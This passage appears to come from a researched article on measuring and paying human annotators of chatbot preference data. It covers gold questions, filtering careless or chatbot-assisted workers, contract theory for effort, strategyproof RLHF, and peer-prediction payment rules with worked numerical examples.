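The experiment also provides little evidence about harder work. The researchers chose the seven scored items because a reward model gave the labelled answer more than a 90% chance of being preferred. They found that people who do well on clear items tend to do well on other clear items. In some of these pairs, one reply begins by refusing or discouraging the request and the other begins by helping, so an annotator could often identify the safer one from its opening words. Reading only the opening words wouldn't help an annotator compare two harmless answers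 that differ in the fourth paragraph. A developer who applies the score to such pairs is assuming that η is the same for every item. Gold questions can't test that assumption, because contested items have no certain answer to compare with.

### Annotators who recognise the test

Gold questions only work while annotators can't identify them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a browser plug-in that lets workers pool what they have seen on a shared server and work out which items are probably gold. The plug-in works because the gold set is small, so the same questions keep coming back, and randomising the questions doesn't prevent this. Preference labelling looks especially vulnerable. If a developer buys one label for each ordinary pair, two annotators who discover they have both seen the same pair can be fairly sure it is a test.

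In the experiments, workers with the plug-in spent more time on the flagged questions but did not neglect the rest, and the overall quality of their work rose. The attack therefore harmed the measurement more than the labels. Some developers show gold questions openly for this reason, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that regular visible tests help sustain quality. But once annotators know which items are tests, a good score on those items is weak evidence of how well they labeled the others.

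Annotators can also pass screening by handing the work to a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and looked for signs of AI use in their written answers. They suspected it in fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks. They couldn't confirm which answers came from a chatbot, and the rates may not carry over to preference labelling, where annotators choose between two texts instead of writing survey answers.

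Tests used to screen annotators have the same weakness. A chatbot can follow an instruction to select a particular option, arguably better than a person can. It will probably also agree with a reward model about the clearest pairs, and give the same answer when it sees a pair again. Asking for written reasons may not help much either. The answers that Xu and Malkin suspected were longer and more detailed than the others, so a check that looks for specific reasons, like the one in *PrivacyAlign*, could favour annotators who use a chatbot. The most useful evidence in the survey was the record of what people copied and pasted, which a developer can collect without knowing the right answers.

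### Labels from unvetted users

Chatbot companies can also collect preferences from their users by occasionally showing them two answers and asking which is better. Users know what they wanted from their own prompts, but nobody has checked whether they read both answers. The company can't plant gold questions, because users write the prompts, and it can't make users judge the same pair twice.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, get around this by taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while casual ones will choose it about half the time. If attentive users prefer it in a share μ of comparisons, a user with commitment level η chooses it with probability

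$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose μ is 0.74 and a user picks the stronger model in 31 of 50 comparisons, or 62%. The best estimate of η is 0.12/0.24, or 0.5, but with only 50 comparisons the margin of error runs from almost 0 to more than 1. Cai and Li therefore use expectation–maximisation to estimate how attentiveness varies across all users, and combine that with each user's record. They then rank the users and discard the labels of those at the bottom.

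They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. Attentive choices followed a reward model's scores, and casual ones were random. In each of their four main comparisons, a language model trained on the labels of the top 80% of users did better than one trained on all the labels. With one mix of users, for example, its answers beat the original model's 67% of the time, compared with 63% for the model trained on all the labels. When both answers came from the same model, so that μ was 0.5, filtering made no difference to the win rate because attentive and casual users looked alike.

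The simulation shows the method can find careless users if real users behave as the model assumes. But the method has the same gap as the expert check. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or attentive to one comparison in five with μ at 1. Cai and Li assume the company knows μ, and suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate it. With 30 labels, the margin of error on a μ of 0.74 would be about 16 percentage points, and that error would affect every user's score.

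The method also assumes that μ is the same for everyone. A user who reads both answers and prefers the weaker model's shorter replies half the time will look the same as someone choosing at random. Cai and Li suggest dividing users into groups when their prompts differ. This could help if the weaker model is better at some kinds of request, but not if two people ask the same things and want different answers.

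### Removing careful annotators by mistake

Developers often drop the annotators with the lowest scores. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) examined whom this removes, using two datasets in which earlier checks had already identified careless workers, or spammers. DICES-350, the set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, had 19 spammers among 123 annotators. The other dataset, a survey of Mechanical Turk workers about their own experiences, had 40 among 207.

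They scored annotators with three common methods that use only the labels. The first was each person's average Cohen's kappa with the other annotators. The second, MACE, resembles the η model but lets a careless annotator favour one answer instead of choosing at random. The third, CrowdTruth, measures agreement while allowing for ambiguous items.

On the survey, none of the methods classified workers more accurately than calling nobody a spammer. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE did better than that, but only when they removed a small share of annotators, and they did best at 2% to 4%. Removing more than about 5% moved the average ratings further from those of the genuine annotators. Since 15% to 19% of the annotators were spammers, a developer who knew the true number and removed that many from the bottom of the list would have made the data worse.

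The methods failed partly because they are based on the assumption that careless people answer erratically. Most of the spammers labelled in patterns similar to everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, so they were less random than the honest annotators. This also casts doubt on the coin-tossing assumption in Liu and colleagues' model, at least for rating tasks. But in preference labelling, the better answer can appear on either side, so always clicking the left one would look random when checked against an expert's answers.

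The joke about the senator shows how agreement scores can reward such behaviour. Suppose 40% of annotators honestly find such jokes harmful and 60% don't. Someone who marks everything "not harmful" without reading will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 60% of the time. A careful annotator from the minority will agree only 40% of the time, and so will be screened out first.

Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets but found only these two suitable. Neither contains preference labels, and the original checks may have misidentified some spammers. Still, the problem seems likely to affect any task where careful people disagree. The researchers recommend adding other information, such as the time spent on each item or answers to unambiguous test questions.

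Another option is to model the disagreement directly. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates separate true labels for majority and minority groups of annotators, so that a consistent difference between the groups doesn't count as error. In simulations it recovered both sets of labels even when the minority supplied a quarter as much data. Its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as the spam rate rose from 0 to 25%, and it can perform poorly when too few minority annotators have labelled an item. It also can't keep a person's unusual view from being counted as error if that view doesn't follow the groups in the model.

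An annotator's reliability score can be low because there is too little data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated a score for each annotator in two preference datasets. Most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, with a long tail below 0.4. The researchers found that this tail consisted mainly of people who had labelled very few items, so a fixed cutoff would have removed them with little evidence of how careful they were.

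Filtering by self-consistency has a similar problem, because even careful readers can be inconsistent when they have no settled opinion. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, and majority verdicts also changed. The choice of filter therefore matters a great deal, but the shift doesn't show that the filtered ratings are better, since the annotators who remained may differ from those removed in their views as well as in their care.

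Coyne says a developer has to decide, among other things, whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected responses. Removing them makes sense if their job is to apply the designers' judgement, but not if the labels are meant to record what a community thinks. A developer who wants the community's view needs evidence of carelessness that doesn't depend on which answer the person chose, such as a label that arrived before anyone could have read the text.

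## Paying annotators so that careful work is worth their while

Screening estimates an annotator's commitment level, η, and treats it as fixed. An incentive scheme uses the same kinds of check but ties pay to the results in order to change η. The annotator chooses η after learning how the company pays, so an estimate made under one scheme may not hold under another. Someone who takes care on 80% of items for a flat fee might take care on 90% for a bonus, or only 70% after learning that 70% is enough to earn it.

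Economists study such situations with a principal–agent model, in which a principal pays an agent for work that the principal can't fully observe. Liu and colleagues apply the model to preference labelling, with the company as principal and the annotator as agent.

### Choosing how much care to take

The company first offers a contract, a rule that sets the annotator's payment from the check results. The annotator then decides whether to accept it and what η to choose.

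Suppose the annotator could get £600 a week from other work or from time off. Careful reading is tiring, and each extra bit of care is harder than the last, so suppose also that taking care on a share η of the week's items costs the annotator the equivalent of £200η². This cost is zero for someone who labels every item at random, £162 at η = 0.9 and £200 at η = 1. Near η = 0.9, one more percentage point of care costs about £3.60.

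Careful labels are worth money to the company, though with diminishing returns. Suppose that at η = 0.9 another percentage point of care is also worth £3.60 to it. The company should then aim for 0.9 rather than full attention, because further care would cost more than it was worth.

If the company could see η, it could pay £762 for η = 0.9 and nothing for any lower η. The £762 covers the £600 the annotator gives up and the £162 of effort. Economists call this outcome the first-best, and Liu and colleagues judge real contracts by how far the company falls short of it.

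In practice the company can't see η. If it pays a flat £762, the annotator in the model labels everything at random and keeps the money. A workable contract has to make the job worth taking (the participation constraint) and make the intended level of care the annotator's own best choice (the incentive constraint). The company's problem is therefore

$$\max_{\text{contract}}\ \mathbb{E}[\mu(\eta) - w] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[G(w)\mid\eta] - C(\eta) \ge U_0, \qquad \eta \in \arg\max_{\eta'}\ \mathbb{E}[G(w)\mid\eta'] - C(\eta')$$

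Here *w* is the payment, *G*(*w*) is what it is worth to the annotator, *C*(η) is the cost of effort, *U*₀ is the value of turning the job down, and μ(η) is what the labels are worth to the company. *G* flattens as pay rises, which makes the annotator risk-averse, so they prefer a certain £762 to a gamble that averages £762. The model also assumes that the company knows all these functions, which is a strong assumption when the annotator is a stranger on a labelling platform.

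### Pay in proportion to the check results

A linear contract pays the annotator a fixed amount for each percentage point of checks passed. The expert check and the repeat check both have a pass rate of (1 + *c*η)/2, where η is the annotator's care and *c* measures how closely the result depends on it. One more percentage point of care therefore raises the expected pass rate by *c*/2 points. That extra care takes £3.60 of effort, so to make it worthwhile the company has to pay £3.60 ÷ (*c*/2), or £7.20/*c*, for each point of the pass rate.

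With a repeat check that has *c* = 0.9, that comes to £8 a point. If the contract also pays a base of £38, an annotator who chooses η can expect £438 + £360η in pay, at a cost of £200η² in effort. Pay minus the cost of effort is largest at η = 0.9, where it is exactly £600, so the contract meets both constraints.

One check a week would be enough for an annotator who cared only about average pay. The company could pay £838 if the two labels matched and £38 if they didn't, and η = 0.9 would still be the best choice, with the same average pay of £762. Liu and colleagues note that the company then loses nothing, however few items it checks. Extra checks help because real people dislike such gambles and want more money to accept them.

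With 100 repeat checks, luck alone moves weekly pay by only about £23 (one standard deviation). Luck matters much more when an expert checks close pairs, where the annotator and the expert each have a 60% chance of preferring the same answer and *c* is only 0.04. Each point of the pass rate then has to be worth £180, and with 100 checks the standard deviation of weekly pay is £899. Base pay would have to be minus £8,562, and in about one week in ten the annotator would owe the company £462 or more. Few people would sign such a contract, and Liu and colleagues' results assume that wages stay within fixed bounds.

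The table compares these two checks with a repeat check on less consistent annotators. The *c* of 0.36 for that repeat check is calculated from the 68.0% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, assuming those participants were always careful.

| Check | *c* | Information per check, *I* | Pay per point | Swing with 100 checks | Checks needed for a £23 swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 60/40 pairs | 0.04 | 0.0016 | £180 | £899 | 147,000 |
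| Repeat, less consistent annotators | 0.36 | 0.14 | £20 | £95 | 1,600 |
| Repeat, consistent annotators | 0.9 | 2.36 | £8 | £23 | 100 |

The third column is the Fisher information, which measures how much a single check reveals about small changes in η:

$$I = \frac{c^2}{1 - c^2\eta^2}$$

At η = 0.9, the information in each check, *I*, is 0.0016/0.9987, or about 0.0016, when *c* is 0.04, and 0.81/0.3439, or about 2.36, when *c* is 0.9. Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the first-best under linear pay is of order 1/(*I n*), where *n* is the number of checks. Doubling either the number of checks or the information in each one therefore roughly halves the shortfall. Linear pay based on the weaker check (*c* = 0.04) needs about 1,470 times as many checks to do as well as linear pay based on the stronger one.

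They also prove that no contract can make the shortfall shrink faster than order 1/(*I n*). The theorem concerns only this rate, so another contract might still have a shortfall that is, for example, half as large at every *n*.

### Why a bonus works less well than it seems

Companies often prefer a simpler contract with a base payment and a fixed bonus for passing a test. Suppose the company repeats 100 items and pays a £210 bonus if at least 86 pairs of labels match, with *c* again at 0.9. The annotator's best choice is η = 0.9, which gives an average of 90.5 matches. The annotator then misses the bonus through bad luck in about 5% of weeks.

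Now suppose the company repeats 1,000 items and keeps the pass mark at 86%. Ordinary test theory suggests that this is a much better test, because an annotator who stayed at η = 0.9 would miss the bonus in only about two weeks out of a million. In general, the chance of failing someone whose ability is a fixed distance above the pass mark falls exponentially as the test gets longer.

But the annotator can work this out too, and no longer needs such a wide safety margin. Cutting η to 0.85 saves about £18 of effort a week and costs only £3 in expected bonus, because the annotator still fails only about one week in 70. With 10,000 checks, the annotator's best choice of η falls to 0.82. The company therefore gets less care for the same bonus as its measurements become more precise.

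In their paper on gold questions, Liu and colleagues describe this as the annotator "shrinking" effort towards the edge of the failing region. This happens because extra care raises the chance of a bonus mainly when the annotator is close to the pass mark. An annotator well above the mark would almost certainly pass anyway, so extra care earns almost nothing. More checks narrow the range in which care makes a difference, so the annotator reduces effort to stay near the top of that range.

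The company can respond by raising the pass mark. The table gives the pass marks that would keep η at 0.9 with the bonus still at £210.

| Checks | η if the pass mark stays at 86% | Pass mark that keeps η at 0.9 | Chance of missing the bonus at that mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 86% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 88.4% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 89.7% | 0.4% |

A higher threshold restores the annotator's effort but leaves them close to it, so their chance of failure falls slowly as the number of checks, *n*, grows. A risk-averse annotator wants extra pay for that chance, so the company's shortfall also falls slowly. Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall is of order 1/√(*I n* log *n*). Going from 100 checks to 10,000 cuts it by a factor of about 14 under a bonus contract and by a factor of 100 under linear pay.

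This reverses an earlier result by Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), who proved in *Monitoring with Rich Data* that bonus contracts approach the first-best exponentially fast, as fast as any contract can, while linear pay does much worse. They assumed that a worker chooses among a limited number of effort levels. If annotators could choose only η = 0.8 or η = 0.9, they could not reduce their effort slightly. In the long run, each extra 100 checks would then cut the chance of wrongly refusing the bonus by about two thirds.

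In their setting, the pass mark should be as lenient as possible without making the lower effort level worthwhile. With plenty of data, failing people who did the work is a bigger source of waste than passing people who didn't. They cite a survey in which firms with bonus schemes most commonly reported paying the bonus to 75–100% of their workers.

So which contract is better depends on whether annotators can adjust their effort finely. Liu and colleagues think they can, and that seems right for someone with 1,000 items to label, who can always skim ten more. Some people may have only a few ways of working, such as reading everything or reading only the first paragraph. But a model with a few fixed effort levels has a less demanding benchmark, because the best level for the company may lie between two of them.

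The choice between linear pay and the bonus may not make much difference in money. Economists often assume that the value of pay grows with its logarithm. The extra pay needed to cover a risk is then roughly the variance of pay divided by twice its average. With 100 repeat checks and *c* at 0.9, that is about £0.36 a week for linear pay and £1.40 for the bonus. For linear pay based on the expert check, it is more than £500, though this is a rough figure because the swings are larger than the pay itself. A company with a good check can use either contract, but changing the contract won't make up for a poor check. Frick and colleagues similarly note that their theorems describe how fast the shortfall shrinks, but not how large it is for any particular number of checks.

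These rates leave out another advantage of a bonus. In the paper on gold questions, Liu and colleagues note that linear pay gives the company less control over what the annotator does. Suppose careful work is 15% harder for the annotator than the company thought, and the company raises the base pay enough to keep them. Under the linear contract, the annotator's best choice falls from 0.90 to 0.78. Under the bonus contract with 1,000 checks, it stays very close to 0.90 because it depends more on the pass mark than on how hard the work is.

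### What experiments with paid workers found

All the rates above are theorems, and Liu and colleagues support them with simulations. They haven't shown that paying preference annotators this way makes them more careful. Their experiment with 90 people on Prolific included a bonus, worth half the base payment, for answering both gold questions correctly. But they offered it to everyone, so the results can show which questions sort annotators better but not whether the bonus raised anyone's effort.

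Better evidence comes from other kinds of online work, though it is old. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 1,000 workers looked for 20 spelling mistakes that researchers had inserted in an article. All were offered 50 cents, and some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Those offered this bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers offered no bonus (p = 0.042).

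Workers who got the extra dollar unconditionally improved by the same amount, which the simple model doesn't predict. Ho and colleagues suspected that workers feared rejection, since a requester on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for poor work. To test this, they told some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee the base payment. Among those with no bonus, the guarantee reduced the number of mistakes found by 1.5. Flat pay can therefore motivate careful work if workers think they could lose it, and a larger payment gives them more to lose. The conditional bonus was still cheaper, at an average of 97 cents per worker compared with $1.50.

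A five-cent bonus had little or no effect, and each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found. Within a wide range, the pass mark mattered less than the size of the bonus. Marks of 25% and 75% produced similar gains, although the gain at 25% was only marginally significant. A mark of 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

Ho and colleagues told one group of workers that they needed to find five mistakes in an article to earn a bonus, and another that they needed to find 25% of what other workers found. The article had 20 mistakes, so the two targets were roughly the same, but the workers didn't know that. Those with the fixed target of five found 1.9 fewer mistakes than the other group. Judging by the averages, they also did slightly worse than people with no bonus. This fits the prediction that people put in less effort when the pass mark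 is low and clearly stated. However, they didn't stop reading any earlier than the others, so something else may explain the gap.

Bonuses also improved performance when workers had to spot differences between pictures, but not when they transcribed handwriting or recordings of people with strong accents. Handwriting left little room for improvement, since workers with no bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, but on the recordings they got only 75.4% right. Ho and colleagues think a bonus works only when more effort produces better work. Workers who spent longer did better on the spelling and picture tasks, but not on the transcriptions.

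They suggest running a small pilot at a flat rate before offering a bonus, to see whether slower workers do better. A developer could do this with gold questions, whose answers are known, but not with contested pairs of answers, because there is no score to compare with the time spent. More effort probably helps annotators compare two long answers, up to a point. It may not help them spot an invented medical study if they lack the knowledge to recognise it.

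Paying for the amount of work is riskier. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, workers drew boxes around objects in images, some of which contained many more objects than others. Average scores for how well the boxes overlapped with the correct ones were 73.7 with the ordinary flat payment, 69.1 when pay varied with the workload of each image, and 59.5 when workers received a bonus for workload afterwards. The scores don't show why quality was lower when pay depended on workload.

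### Annotators who want to steer the model

All of this concerns effort, but an attentive annotator may also misreport on purpose to influence how the model behaves. A supporter of the party-switching senator might enjoy the joke about rented votes but still mark it as harmful, hoping the chatbot will stop telling such jokes.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who care about the finished model. It calls a training method strategyproof if no annotator can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other annotators report. It assumes that each annotator values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and that the developer wants the model with the highest average value across annotators.

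Their proof that existing methods fail this test includes a simple example with two features, which we can call detail and warmth. One annotator values only detail and another values only warmth. The model can learn style A, which scores 0.5 on both, or style B, which scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth.

| | Style A | Style B | Style the developer picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value to the first annotator | 0.5 | 0.75 | |
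| True value to the second annotator | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 | A |
| Total if the first pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 | B |

The first annotator gains by choosing as if they disliked warmth as much as they like detail. Style A then appears worth nothing to them (0.5 − 0.5), so the developer picks style B. The first annotator's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second annotator's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic annotator can make a method designed to maximise average value produce an almost worthless model. They can do this by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

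The same paper proves that with *k* annotators, any fully strategyproof method, meaning one that nobody can manipulate, can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best achievable average value, however many labels they provide. For a group of 40, about the size of InstructGPT's, that is 2.5%.

The proof treats training as an election in which annotators vote for the model's behaviour. Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that a voting rule that never rewards misreporting either always follows one particular voter or only ever chooses between two options fixed in advance. The first kind does badly when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and the second does badly when nobody likes either option. So no training method can be both immune to manipulation and reliably close to the best model, unless the developer can assume something more about the problem. These failures are worst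 cases, however, and the theorem doesn't imply that a method immune to manipulation would lose 97.5% of the value with ordinary annotators.

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a compromise based on medians. Their method estimates how much weight each annotator puts on each feature, then takes the median for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it plans for the worst plausible medians. Suppose three annotators weight warmth at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. If the third pretends theirs is 10, the mean rises from 0.43 to 3.57, but the median stays at 0.5.

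The method is approximately strategyproof. An annotator can gain at most order κ√(*d*/*n*) by misreporting, where *d* is the number of features, *n* is now the number of comparisons per annotator, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover some possible model behaviours poorly. With *k* annotators, the loss in average value is of order √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*), omitting a coverage factor similar to κ from the second term. The first term arises because a median can differ from an average, and it shrinks only as the developer adds annotators. Adding annotators increases the second term, which shrinks as each annotator labels more comparisons.

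These guarantees require that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others. The example above breaks this assumption, because the model can add detail only by reducing warmth. Real answers often involve similar trade-offs, such as between completeness and brevity. The guarantees also require a known list of features and values that add up across them. The researchers prove their results but do not test them on real annotators, so how often annotators try to steer a model remains an open question.

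A contractor paid by the item probably has little reason to try to influence the outcome. Some can have the opportunity, though, since the 20 or so most prolific workers behind Anthropic's early data each supplied about 4% of the labels on average. People who volunteer to compare chatbots, or who sit on a panel deciding how a model should treat political jokes, may care much more about the outcome.

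### Pay rewards what the check measures

The median-based method uses no payments, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider impractical in many applications. Payments based on the checks described so far wouldn't stop a strategic annotator anyway. Someone who consistently pretends to dislike warmth will give the same answer when a pair is repeated and will correctly answer gold questions about other things, so the company would pay them in full.

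Pay can also create a reason to misreport. Under the linear contract with repeat checks, an annotator who reads carefully 90% of the time earns £762 on average and spends £162 worth of effort. An annotator who always picks the longer answer passes every check, so they earn £838 and hardly have to read.

An expert check has a different weakness, which is that it can reward annotators for predicting the expert's preferences instead of reporting their own. Suppose each pair has one poem that the annotator and the expert each independently have a 70% chance of preferring. Honest, careful labels then match the expert's 58% of the time, but an annotator who learns the expert's taste and always reports the expert's likelier choice will match 70% of the time. With *c* at 0.16, linear pay has to be £45 a week per percentage point of agreement, so this annotator earns an extra £540 a week.

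Whether this is a problem for the company depends on what the labels are supposed to record. If annotators are supposed to apply the designers' judgement, and the expert represents the designers, predicting the expert is their job and the £540 rewards them for doing it well. If the labels are supposed to record the annotators' own preferences, the company is paying £540 a week for false reports, and a larger incentive will lead annotators to make more of them.

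## Rewarding agreement with other annotators when there is no answer key

Without an expert whose view is the right standard, a developer can compare annotators with each other. Payment rules that score one person's reports against other people's are known as peer prediction. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published the first such rule in 2005, and later researchers have mostly intended their rules for restaurant reviews, image labels and students marking each other's essays.

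A developer might show annotators pairs of answers. In every pair, 80% of people would prefer one answer and 20% the other, and the favourite is equally likely to appear on the left or the right. Nobody, including the developer, knows which answer is the favourite.

### Output agreement

The simplest rule pays annotators for matching a colleague:

$$s_i = \mathbb{1}[r_{ik} = r_{jk}]$$

Annotator *i* gets one point on item *k* if their label, *r*ᵢₖ, matches that of a randomly chosen colleague *j*, and nothing otherwise. Two careful annotators will match on 68% of items (0.8² + 0.2²). Someone who prefers the left-hand answer should therefore expect a colleague to prefer it too, so reporting that preference honestly gives them the best chance of earning the point.

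Output agreement, which rewards annotators for matching a colleague, encourages honest answers only if each annotator's own view is also the most likely view of a colleague. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls this condition the self-dominating assumption. It fails for the joke about the senator, because an annotator who is among the 40% who find it harmful, and who knows roughly how opinion divides, is more likely to match a colleague by lying. Output agreement also gives the full reward to a group of annotators who always choose the option on the left.

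### Correlated agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh fixed the second problem for two-option questions in 2013 by subtracting the agreement that would occur between unrelated items. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended their rule to any number of options and called it correlated agreement. With two options it is

$$s_i = \mathbb{1}[r_{ik} = r_{jk}] - \mathbb{1}[r_{i\ell} = r_{jm}]$$

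where *k* is an item that both annotators labelled, and ℓ and *m* are two other items, one labelled by each of them. The correction resembles the one in Cohen's kappa. Annotators who always click on the left match on the same item and also across different items, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Coin tossers match half the time in both cases and also average 0. Careful annotators match 68% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on different ones, so they average 0.18. Annotators must not know which items the developer will use for the bonus and which for the penalty.

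The rule also treats the minority on the senator joke better. If annotators mark 10% of all items harmful, reporting "harmful" on the joke earns an average of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, while reporting "not harmful" earns 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. But someone who finds the joke harmless, and can see that it will divide people, now also earns more by calling it harmful. Shnayder and colleagues rule this out by assuming that annotators know nothing about an item except their own judgement of it.

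Preference forms often have more than two options, such as "slightly better" and "much better". Simple matching then gives annotators a reason to blur the scale, because two people who report every preference as "slightly better" will match more often. To prevent this, correlated agreement first works out which labels tend to occur together:

$$\Delta_{ab} = P(a,b) - P(a)P(b)$$

Here *P*(*a*,*b*) is how often one annotator reports *a* and the other reports *b* on the same item, and *P*(*a*)*P*(*b*) is how often that would happen on unrelated items. Any two labels with a positive Δ count as a match. "Slightly better" may therefore match "much better", in which case annotators gain nothing by blurring the two, but the rule may not reward them for keeping the two apart either. Shnayder and colleagues checked this on 104 questions from online courses in which students marked each other's work.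 For roughly half of the questions, the rule could not distinguish between at least two of the grades.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, each annotator gives a label and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method then rewards labels that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, give the example of an answer that 50% of people choose when the average prediction was 25%. This answer is surprisingly common, so the people who chose it score well. They would score badly if the average prediction had been 75%.

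For an annotator who chooses answer *k* and predicts that a share *y*ₐ of people will choose each answer *a*, the score is

$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_a \bar{x}_a \log\frac{y_a}{\bar{x}_a}$$

where *x̄* is the actual share choosing an answer and *ȳ* is the average predicted share (a geometric mean). The first term rewards the label. With natural logarithms, it is log(0.50/0.25) = 0.69 in the first example and log(0.50/0.75) = −0.41 in the second. The second term is a penalty for inaccurate predictions, and it is zero only when the annotator predicts the shares exactly.

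The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose annotators know that 80% of people will prefer one of two poems, but not which one. Someone who prefers poem A should think A is probably the favourite and predict that 68% of people will choose it. Someone who prefers B should predict that only 32% will choose A. If A is in fact the favourite, 80% choose it and the average prediction is about 58%, so A is surprisingly common. Before the results are known, an annotator who prefers A can expect to earn 0.13 from the first term by reporting A and to lose 0.43 by reporting B.

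This requires everyone to start with the same beliefs about how opinion might divide and to update them by Bayes' rule. It also requires so many respondents that no single answer noticeably changes the share each option receives, which Carvalho and Larson consider by far the most stringent of their assumptions. Preference datasets with one or two labels per pair have far too few respondents. Asking for predictions also adds work to every item, and Shnayder and colleagues doubt that people are good at making them.

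Researchers have also begun to apply peer prediction to AI models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used it to evaluate and train models without answer keys. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward. This training cut the rate at which a model changed its answer under user pressure from 23% to 4%.

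### What a truthful equilibrium guarantees

A group is in equilibrium when nobody in it can gain by being the only one to change their behaviour. In a truthful equilibrium, everyone considers the items carefully and reports honestly. All three rules have a truthful equilibrium if their assumptions hold. An annotator who believes that colleagues are careful and honest has no financial reason to be careless or dishonest, provided the pay is high enough to cover the effort.

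Rewarding agreement gives annotators no reason to read the answers if they believe their colleagues are guessing, because reading can't help them match labels that don't depend on the answers. Every peer-prediction rule therefore has at least one equilibrium in which the labels contain no information. Designers can hope that the truthful equilibrium pays better than the others.

Shnayder and colleagues prove that, within their model, correlated agreement has a property they call informed truthfulness. No combination of strategies pays annotators more on average than honest reporting, and any strategy that ignores the items pays strictly less.

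The proof assumes that annotators care only about their pay. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business, so the guarantee doesn't cover an annotator who wants to change how the chatbot treats senators.

It also assumes that any two annotators' judgements are positively related, which may not be true when tastes differ. The careful annotators' average of 0.18 could come from a population in which the same 20% of people are in the minority on every pair. People in the majority would then match a random colleague 80% of the time and earn 0.3, while those in the minority would match 20% of the time and earn −0.3. The minority would earn more by tossing a coin, and more still by reporting the opposite of what they think.

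Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only attention and honesty. If the developer meant "actionable" by "helpful" but the annotators all take it to mean "informative", they can be in a truthful equilibrium and earn full pay for labels that measure the wrong thing.

### When everyone can see which answer is longer

The largest gap in the guarantee is the assumption that the only thing an annotator can learn about an item is which answer they prefer after reading both. Annotators can see many other things at a glance, including which answer is longer. We assume for now that length is unrelated to which answer people prefer, and that the longer answer appears on the left half the time.

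| What all annotators do | Match on the same item | Match across items | Output agreement pays | Correlated agreement pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always click on the left | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Read carefully (80/20 split) | 68% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Correlated agreement deals with the first two shortcuts but scores picking the longer answer nearly three times as high as careful reading. As with kappa, the correction doesn't help, because length varies from item to item. With two options, the highest average score any group can earn is 0.5. Careful annotators could reach it only by never disagreeing, which is unrealistic for preferences.

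An annotator who picks the longer answer while everyone else reads carefully earns nothing, so the truthful equilibrium can survive a few lazy annotators. But if a share *q* of colleagues pick the longer answer, doing the same earns 0.5*q*, while careful reading earns 0.18(1 − *q*). Picking the longer answer earns more once about 26% of colleagues do it, even if reading takes no effort.

The Bayesian truth serum has a similar weakness. If everyone picks the longer answer and correctly predicts that everyone else will, each person scores zero. If everyone judges honestly, the average score is also zero, because all the scores in the formula above add up to zero. Honest annotators therefore do the extra work of reading the answers for the same average score.

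Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the problem, mentioning graders who might judge an essay by its length or syllables per word, and image labellers who might go by the colour of the top-left pixel. For safety, they require the intended judgement to produce a higher score than any of these alternatives. This seems achievable for questions such as whether a photograph shows a dog, where careful people nearly always agree, but not for most comparisons between two poems.

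Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this problem affects every rule that calculates pay from annotators' reports alone, works for any group of three or more, and requires no advance knowledge of how their judgements are related. For every such rule, there are situations in which all the annotators would be better off reporting an easily seen feature that is useless to the developer.

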